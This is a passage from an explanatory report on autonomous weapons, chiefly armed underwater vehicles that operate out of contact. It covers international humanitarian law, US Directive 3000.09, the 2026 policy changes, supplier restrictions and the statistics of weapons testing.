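Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It does not specify when an attack begins if a machine chooses the target days after launch. Sari notes that *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) considered three possible moments: when a person activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a possible target, and when it selects that target for attack.

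The ICRC treats each strike on a separate target as a separate attack but considers all of them to begin when the weapon is activated. If an AUV activated on day one fired at one submarine on day two and another on day eight, both attacks would have begun on day one. The commander would have had to judge both before the AUV sailed. If an attack began only when the AUV selected a target, many of the legal duties would arise when no person could carry them out.

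Whether a mission counts as one attack or several also affects proportionality. Suppose a swarm destroys nine tanks in open country and a tenth beside a crowded clinic. If the mission counted as one attack, the commander could weigh the advantage of destroying all ten tanks against the deaths at the clinic, but if each strike counted as a separate attack, only the advantage of destroying the tenth tank could justify those deaths.

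Britain, Australia, Germany and several other states hold that the military advantage means the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that even a whole attack must have definite limits. The ICRC would judge strikes together if they serve one concrete aim, such as disabling an air-defence network, but would judge unrelated strikes separately. The ICRC's rule seems safer for weapons that stay active for days, because otherwise a commander could justify more civilian harm by making the mission longer.

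### Mines that must become harmless

States made rules for weapons outside their users' control long before AI. Russia and Japan used large numbers of contact mines in their war of 1904–05, which led states to adopt Hague Convention VIII in 1907 to protect merchant shipping. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids states to:

- lay unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
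- lay anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
- use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 applies only if every state fighting in a war is a party to it. Haines's *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (2014) concludes that the Convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, but that it has influenced customary law on sea mines. The Convention's mine rules cover only mines that explode on contact, though states have since applied the basic restrictions more widely.

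The torpedo rule has the clearest consequence for an armed AUV. Any torpedo it fires must sink or otherwise become harmless if it misses, just like one fired from a crewed submarine. An AUV that itself explodes against a ship may also count as a torpedo. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, think it would probably be classified as one if it was designed for a single use, but not if it could be recovered and reused. Even if a single-use AUV counts as a torpedo, it is unclear when one that searches for days has missed.

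*From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, suggests that future law should require uncrewed vessels to neutralise themselves within an hour of losing contact with their operators. Under that rule, an AUV that made contact once a day could hunt for only one hour in every 24, even if each contact rearmed it.

The rule for anchored mines offers a more permissive comparison. An AUV that stays inside its permitted area resembles a moored mine, and it would have to disarm if it left the area or could no longer establish its position. But states that stop watching their anchored mines must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit, and a navy would rarely want to reveal where its AUV was searching for targets.

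### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they might approve an armed AUV for the deep ocean but not for a busy strait. Even where they approve it, a particular patrol can still be unlawful.

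A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this probably rules out weapons that continue learning after launch and behave in ways their users cannot foresee. It has similar doubts about complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from many interactions. Engineers can prevent learning after launch by freezing the model beforehand.

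The ICRC also says that a state must repeat the review after a change that affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. This could be hard to reconcile with the kind of rapid retraining the US Navy has achieved in Project AMMO, because lawyers reviewing an armed vehicle would need test results for each significant update.

### Is an AUV a warship?

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings, have a commissioned officer in command and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. The US Navy's legal handbook and the 2025 Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, say the officer and crew can work remotely. *From technology to law* argues that the crew must be on board and that software cannot hold an officer's commission. Nasu and Letts leave the question open because the definition dates from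 1907 and its drafters had only crewed ships in mind.

The argument for a remote crew is weaker when the AUV is out of contact. An officer who gave it orders yesterday may still be in command, but it is harder to say that people ashore are crewing a vessel they cannot reach. The classification has practical consequences:

| Status | May it attack in war? | May it cross another state's territorial sea? |
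|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes, if its passage is innocent and it surfaces and shows its flag |
| Government ship that is not a warship | Only if a warship launched it and keeps sufficient control, or in self-defence | Yes, on the same terms |
| Weapon | Yes, its state may use it like a torpedo or mine | No, unless the coastal state agrees |

The middle category would fit an armed AUV poorly, because a vehicle that sailed from port and lost contact would have no warship controlling it. Classifying the vehicle as a weapon avoids that problem but limits where it may travel in peacetime. Some coastal states already require notice before foreign warships pass, and they might object more strongly to an armed vehicle with nobody on board.

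In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while a US government vessel, the USNS Bowditch, was recovering it. China returned it within days. Nasu and Letts conclude that China had no right to take the glider because it was US government property, however it was classified. The glider was unarmed and close to the Bowditch, so the incident did not settle how states would treat an armed AUV travelling alone. Nasu and Letts expect that a coastal state might seize such a vehicle in its waters, or even destroy it and claim self-defence.

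### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike?

Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces. If their use of a weapon broke the law, that state could owe compensation even if no individual had committed a crime. Establishing a particular person's guilt is harder.

| Who | Possible ground for responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Launching the weapon despite knowing it would probably hit civilians | Prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and carelessness may not be enough |
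| Operator | Ignoring the limits, or failing to send a stop order while the link worked | The operator may have had no choice after losing contact |
| Developer | Knowingly helping to build a weapon for unlawful attacks, or hiding a defect | The developer may have warned the military, and did not choose where to use it |
| State | Any unlawful attack by its forces | Victims may find no court that can hear their claim |

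Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates. But software cannot commit a crime, so this rule is hard to apply to errors made by the weapon itself.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that sufficiently autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. He imagined a machine that decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers would be unfair if they had warned that it could choose the wrong targets. Blaming its commander also becomes unfair as the machine decides more for itself, because the commander's orders then determine less of what it does. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

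The ICRC holds that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. This argument is stronger if the commander ignored a known danger, such as navigation drift that could carry an AUV into neutral waters, and weaker if everyone tested the weapon carefully and it failed in a way nobody foresaw.

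Another reply is that the gap is not new. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because of faulty intelligence or a defective missile, and courts do not always find someone criminally responsible. But a military that adopts weapons with unpredictable errors may make such cases more common.

Sparrow's machine also has more freedom than today's weapons. A Harpy applies a target profile that people chose, and its mistakes can often be traced to those choices. Weapons with learned models come somewhat closer to Sparrow's case because their engineers cannot predict each error, but these weapons still do not form their own reasons for attacking.

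Sari quotes a June 2026 draft text from UN experts, which says that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't make a careless launch a crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when nobody is at fault. This would help victims and give states a reason to test their weapons more thoroughly. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for each death.

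## What do governments and suppliers require before such a weapon is fielded?

In the United States, three senior officials must approve any lethal autonomous weapon meant for attack before full development and again before troops may use it. US policy does not require a person to approve each target or to stay in contact with the weapon. Other governments have published less detailed rules. Some AI companies have added their own limits but can do little to enforce them once a model runs on a weapon's own computer.

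### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy and defines the three categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Weapons in all three must pass tests and a legal review. The Department of Defense also requires senior approval for autonomous weapons, with some exemptions. The table applies the directive's 2023 text to weapons like those in the earlier examples.

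| Weapon | Senior approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can only fly on to a target an operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous. |
| The same drone with a second mode for finding its own targets | Yes | Any autonomous mode counts, even if crews seldom use it. |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | An exemption covers the defence of crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. |
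| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. |
| AUV that fires back at an attacker while out of contact | Yes | Nobody can intervene, so the exemption for supervised weapons does not apply. |
| AUV that hunts one class of submarine | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defensive. |
| Moored mine that releases a homing torpedo | No | The directive does not cover mines. |

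Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and lacks the restriction to sudden or massed attacks that applies to crewed ships and bases. It covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people, but a boat with a crew on board appears to count as equipment. An armed uncrewed vessel could therefore attack a crewed boat that its software took for a threat, and the weapon would not need senior approval as long as an operator could intervene.

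### What the officials must establish

Engineers can research, build and test prototypes without senior approval, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses. The first review comes when a weapon is about to enter formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. At the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials have to verify different things each time:

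| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this. |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attacks within the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator. | No separate finding |
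| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful. | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures. | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. |
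| Operators | No separate finding | Operators understand the weapon's limits and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

The officials must also check both times that the weapon's AI fits the department's ethical principles.

The requirement to limit the area was new in 2023; the 2012 text mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area, but the directive sets no maximum for either. The ten-day patrol in a box of 600 km² could meet the requirement, and so could a two-month patrol of a much larger area if the officials accepted it.

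The directive also sets no maximum error rate. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". The new wording better reflects what tests can show, but it leaves the officials to decide how much confidence is enough. The under secretary for research is responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could eventually give them a firmer standard.

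An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become "substantially" different. Moving an AUV from the deep Pacific to a crowded strait would probably require one. Retraining its recognition model every few days is a harder case, because each update might be too small to need a review, but after 20 updates the model could behave very differently from the one officials approved.

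In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Scharre calls this an escape clause, and it became easier to use in 2023. Under the 2012 text, the reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can. The 2023 text also dropped a provision that prevented the legal review from being waived. A separate section still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so a weapon with a waiver should get one, but the senior officials would not have to check it.

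The strictness of the process is hard to judge from outside. Without a public record of approvals, refusals and waivers, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons after the 2023 revision.

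### What happens if the link fails

The Department of Defense's 2012 version explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure the weapons would not pick new targets by themselves when communications degraded or failed. The 2023 version has no such rule and relies on its general requirements for testing and limits.

In most cases the result should be the same. A drone designed to start searching for targets when it loses contact with its operator has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is "intended" to function. If a software fault made a jammed drone start searching, the drone would still have counted as semi-autonomous and been exempt from senior review. The old rule required designers to prevent this fault, while the new text leaves it to ordinary testing.

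One of the department's principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A person couldn't do this while a weapon is out of contact, but the text doesn't specify that a person must. If an on-board monitor is enough, an AUV could comply, but only for behaviour that the monitor can detect.

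An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy proposes a more detailed rule and presents it as compatible with the directive. A machine would lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it weakened, and would regain it only after gathering enough new evidence. For example, if an AUV's position estimate became uncertain, the AUV would immediately lose permission to fire, and a single good position fix might not be enough to restore it.

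### The "human in the loop" myth

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons for 2023, writes that the phrase was intentionally left out. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and the human judgment it requires can come before launch.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target and operates where communications are impossible. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then looks for a target, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz thinks these two decisions supply the human judgment that the policy requires. An uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers could meet the same standard if tests had shown that it recognised them accurately.

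Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be much harder to approve because it could encounter so many different situations and targets. The "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without weakening human accountability. By that rule of thumb, an AUV hunting deep in the open ocean is closer to the aircraft than to the tank. However, a missile flies for minutes at most, so its launch is a weak precedent for a ten-day patrol.

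The Pentagon itself helps to reinforce the myth. In June 2026, an official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. The official may have meant decisions to approve a mission, which would be consistent with Horowitz's account. The official also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but that describes current practice rather than a rule.

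Just Security takes the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. Horowitz's reading fits the text better, because the officials could approve such a weapon without changing the directive. Just Security also notes that the department has never directly denied having such weapons in use, and that projects such as Whiplash, which aims to produce autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually result in such weapons.

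### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how commanders choose targets, without announcing it. A new chapter foresees AI acting under human monitoring, but it also warns, according to NDTV, that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It does not change the approval process for weapons, but it shows what kind of weapons the military expects to want.

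On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. In it, he ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The department could have finished a rewrite without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

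The memorandum allows for either looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. But NSPM-11 also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An AUV out of contact would not qualify if this has to be possible during a mission, but it would if the navy can study the records and correct the software afterwards.

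The Pentagon is also reorganising to field such weapons in large numbers. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command start work by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and at scale.

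The president can create the command without new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to grant the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the planners' memo. The plan does not abolish the senior reviews, but the officials who conduct them would be under more pressure because they would have more weapons to review on a tighter schedule. More weapons could also qualify for an "urgent military need" waiver.

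### Would Congress make the rules binding?

The department can rewrite or cancel a directive by itself, but only Congress can change a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of the current policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the existing review process into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also require these weapons to:

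- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The department would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

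These rules would be difficult to apply to a weapon that is out of contact. An AUV can keep records for later, and an expiry time might count as a way to end an attack, but nobody can supervise the AUV or take manual control until it makes contact again. Read strictly, the rules would forbid the ten-day patrol, though a looser reading would allow it if someone supervised the AUV whenever it surfaced. The committee probably didn't intend the strict reading, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

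The House passed its own, simpler version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It omits the Senate committee's proposal, similar to Hegseth's, for a robotic and autonomous systems command. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the floor failed on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise. In early December, a sidebar headline in Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* described support for the new command in the bill as tenuous.

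Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version first. Work would then start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. The Senate committee's likely next chair is Jack Reed, who co-wrote with Senator Chris Coons the bill on which most of the draft rules are based. The rules could return even if they fail this year, but until they pass, the senior reviews will depend on a policy that the department has been ordered to rewrite.

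### Disputes over what the rules cover

The approval process applies to weapon systems, so it covers targeting software only if that software counts as one, as CSIS proposes it should. Suppose the software picks 50 trucks as targets and sends each truck's position to a drone that can only fly to a set point. Someone who examined one of the drones would find nothing autonomous about it, even though software had chosen every target.

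The existing rules may already cover targeting software, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need, and that equipment could include the software. But programme managers could treat the software as a separate planning tool, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS's proposal would close this gap and require a new review whenever the software changed substantially, even if the drones stayed the same. It would be difficult to distinguish software that selects targets from software that only helps people find them, especially if a hurried operator approves whatever the software suggests.

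Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation raises a similar problem about targets. A swarm built to attack only formations that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. If the swarm may also search for tanks that have left the formation, it is arguably choosing targets itself and should have gone through the senior review.

At 30 km/h, a tank could travel 10 km in the 20 minutes between the sighting and the swarm's arrival, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 km². Other tanks in that area could look the same, including any that had broken down or whose crews were surrendering. Just Security argues that the search would break the chain of human judgment behind the original order, and that it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible for an unlawful strike.

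Scharre considers the 2023 definition of a target group the most important clarification in the directive. Just Security's example shows that the definition still does not specify how long a set of targets counts as the same group. The department could fix this by requiring a new decision from an operator after a set time or once the targets have moved a set distance. A swarm that had lost its link would then have to break off its attack when it reached either limit.

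### What other governments have published

The United States has published the most detailed review process of the governments compared here. Britain set out its position in a 2022 policy on defence AI and added rules for all military AI in JSP 936, a 2024 directive. Australia described its system in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. China and Russia have also submitted papers to those talks, while Israel has explained its views there mainly in statements.

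| Government | Main requirement | Could it send an armed AUV out of contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" when weapons identify, select and attack targets | Yes, because people may exercise control by setting the weapon's limits beforehand |
| Australia | Layers of control from design and testing to rules of engagement and evaluation after use | Probably, if the earlier layers are strong enough |
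| China | People must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time | It would not meet the description of an acceptable weapon |
| Russia | Human control, in a form that each state chooses for itself | Yes, because limits on targets, time and area can count as control |
| Israel | Human judgment and compliance with existing law | Apparently, if people exercised enough judgment beforehand |

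JSP 936 is the closest to the American directive. It requires officials to assess ethical risks throughout the life of an AI system and makes named senior officers responsible for this. But it covers much more than weapons, so it is less specific about what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

China's position leaves a large gap, although it sounds the strictest. Its 2022 paper describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and expands its own abilities by learning. A weapon apparently must have all five features to be unacceptable. An AUV with a fixed model and a narrow target profile would lack the last two, so it would be neither acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

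Russia's definition covers uncrewed machines "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator, so it leaves out many weapons. Russia could argue that a loitering munition such as the V2U is ordnance and therefore not covered, even if its software selects the target.

JSP 936 binds British officials, but a paper for diplomatic talks may reveal little about the orders a country's armed forces receive. Reports of V2Us choosing targets in Ukraine are better evidence of what Russia permits than its statements about human control are.

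### Can suppliers set their own limits?

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. A supplier that accepts these terms cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a designation that can exclude a firm from defence work.

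Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may restrict military uses of its product. Companies can still decline to sell to the government, which can still buy from other suppliers.

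The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to use a weapon within the law, and that troops must be able to rely on their equipment. NSPM-11 makes this policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

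This argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation, and weaker against a restriction that both sides know about before they sign. Ukraine's losses when its Starshield links cut out show how dangerous losing a system mid-operation can be, whoever was responsible. On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that its models were not reliable enough, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for a particular aircraft. The department's own principles require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for them. Under an "any lawful use" clause, that requirement still applies, but the department alone decides whether a model is fit for a new use.

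OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February. It argued that its models would not run on autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on board, and it would provide its models only through the cloud. This is largely right for a weapon that is out of contact. But a cloud model could select targets before launch and load them into the weapon's orders. It could also direct an aerial drone over a satellite link while the link lasted. Under CSIS's definition, a cloud model that selected targets would itself be part of a weapon.

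OpenAI's contract also bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The government can change that policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not a human in the loop, so the clause may rule out very little. Limiting the models to the cloud is more useful, because OpenAI can see requests that reach its servers and, if the contract allows it, refuse some of them.

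A supplier loses most of this influence when it hands over a model to run on board. It cannot see what a submerged AUV is doing or remove the model from it, and NSPM-11 tells agencies not to accept a remote off switch. The supplier's remaining choices, all made before delivery, are which model to sell, what to train it to refuse, and which tests to demand.

Open-weight models weaken even these limits. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone can download a model, retrain it and run it without a connection. Retraining can remove the developer's built-in refusals. A licence may prohibit military use, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it and little chance of suing a foreign army. NSPM-11 directs American agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products, and to develop their own where necessary.

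Suppliers' restrictions can therefore delay a military or make it use a less capable model, but they are unlikely to stop one determined to build an autonomous weapon. They matter most for the large models that plan missions and interpret orders. A drone that only has to recognise trucks can use a model with a few million parameters, which a small team can train with public software and pictures. Russian drones already carry Nvidia computers, even though Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, and a model is much easier to copy than a computer.

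## How can anyone check what a weapon will do, or did, out of contact?

People can test a weapon before launch and study its records after an attack, but neither gives certainty. Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, and the records of a strike may be destroyed with the drone or sink with the AUV. The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees American weapons tests and taken its annual reports off the public internet.

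### Four kinds of test

Testers usually start with cheap, artificial tests and move on to expensive, realistic ones. For the AUV that hunts Class K submarines, engineers could first simulate thousands of ten-day patrols. They could add a ceasefire, a faulty speed sensor or a neutral submarine, and check that the vehicle holds its fire when its authorisation expires. But a simulation contains only what someone thought to put in it. In June's Swarm Forge trial, drones proposed attacks on white pickups parked outside the designated area, and a simulation would have included those pickups only if a programmer had thought of them.

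Hardware trials use the real computer, sensors and launch mechanism, first on a bench and then at a range. They can catch faults that a simulation leaves out, such as the compression error that stopped the cucumber detector from finding anything. But testers often place the target and keep other traffic away, so the weapon has little chance to pick the wrong object.

Live exercises add crews, weather, other ships and unreliable links. But a navy usually has no enemy submarine to test against, so one of its own stands in, perhaps towing a loudspeaker that imitates Class K. A good result may then show only that the AUV recognises the loudspeaker. Organisers also keep civilians away for safety, so an exercise may never test whether the AUV would make the most serious mistake, attacking civilians.

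In a test against an active opponent, the submarine's crew would try to slip past the AUV or trick it into firing at a decoy. Such a test finds weaknesses that random trials would probably miss, though a real enemy may use tricks the crew did not think of. The House of Representatives' defence bill for fiscal 2027 would let the Pentagon open regional test hubs, chosen partly for how well they can simulate realistic threats, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that publishes legislation. The bill would also require test corridors for small drones.

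### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a weapon fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation is poor when there are very few trials, so the table uses the exact formula.

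| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A swarm destroyed three targets in January's Swarm Forge test, a result consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. To show a rate below 1%, testers need about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one.

Even a 1% error rate may be too high for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. A weapon used on that scale would attack the wrong object about 100 times if it made that mistake in 1% of flights.

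Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Three hundred recordings of one ferry are not 300 independent trials, because a model that gets the ferry right once will probably get it right again. If a model raised no false alarms on 3,175 different vessels, the number Hashemi and colleagues recorded, its false alarm rate could still be about 0.1%. In the strait with 60 merchant ships a day, that rate would produce about six false alarms in every ten patrols. Testing whole patrols would take much longer, since ten AUVs would need 300 days at sea to complete 300 ten-day patrols.

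The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble what the weapon will meet in war. Suppose the navy moves the AUV to new waters, where one contact in ten is of a kind that did not appear in the trials. The 300 clean trials put no limit on the failure rate for those contacts. In the worst case, the AUV gets all of them wrong, and its overall failure rate is about 11% instead of 1%.

An enemy can make this worse by choosing the conditions. If a decoy fooled the model in one test out of 1,000, an enemy who noticed that it worked could use it in most encounters.

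Software updates weaken the evidence too, because strictly speaking a retrained model has not been tested in any trials. The US Navy can now retrain some underwater models in a few days, but it could hardly run 300 live trials in that time. Engineers can check the new model's recognition well by playing it old recordings overnight. The recordings are a weaker check on the AUV's behaviour, because they don't contain what its sensors would have picked up if the new model had turned it towards a sound.

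### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the American armed services' tests of their new weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and test failures of an anti-aircraft gun, and made it report to the defense secretary and to Congress. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) explains that the office must approve test plans and report results for the most expensive programmes. These cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy.

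Cheap drones can easily fall below both thresholds. At about $2,000 each, 50,000 Shrikes with target lock would cost about $100 million. The office can also oversee smaller programmes. But in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

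In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office and expected them to save more than $300 million a year. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. Unnamed sources told Defense News that the final provocation was the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project.

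*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Positions in naval warfare, which would presumably cover armed AUVs, fell from 15 to 8. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also cites GAO but gives a starting figure of 126.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of the removed programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. Staff told GAO that they now had gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. They would need that knowledge to judge whether a drone's tests included realistic jamming. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented weaknesses, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

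The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, from the $336.1 million it received in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). It also proposed raising total spending on research, development and testing from $210 billion to $344 billion.

### What Congress did about the cut

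Congress has objected repeatedly, but by late November 2026 it had not settled the office's 2027 budget. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. The Pentagon requested the two-thirds cut in its next budget. The members who wrote the letter think GAO's findings show that the department is not meeting this requirement, but the law gives them no simple way to enforce it.

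In June 2025, House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain the staff cuts (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). A year later, their subcommittee's draft spending bill proposed $127.4 million for the office (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is $15 million more than the Pentagon wanted but 62% less than in 2026.

The two defence policy bills would help in other ways. The House bill would require enough senior deputy directors to supervise the office's work, restoring a rank that Hegseth abolished. GAO had found that these officials put the office on a more equal footing with military leaders. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would give the office the added job of making sure autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

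Neither bill has become law, partly because Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In late November, the White House was seeking exemptions in another stopgap funding bill, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Stopgap bills usually continue the previous year's funding, so the delay may protect the office for a few months.

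### What a weapon has to record

To reconstruct a strike, investigators need to know what the weapon sensed, how its software interpreted the data, and what people had allowed it to do.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
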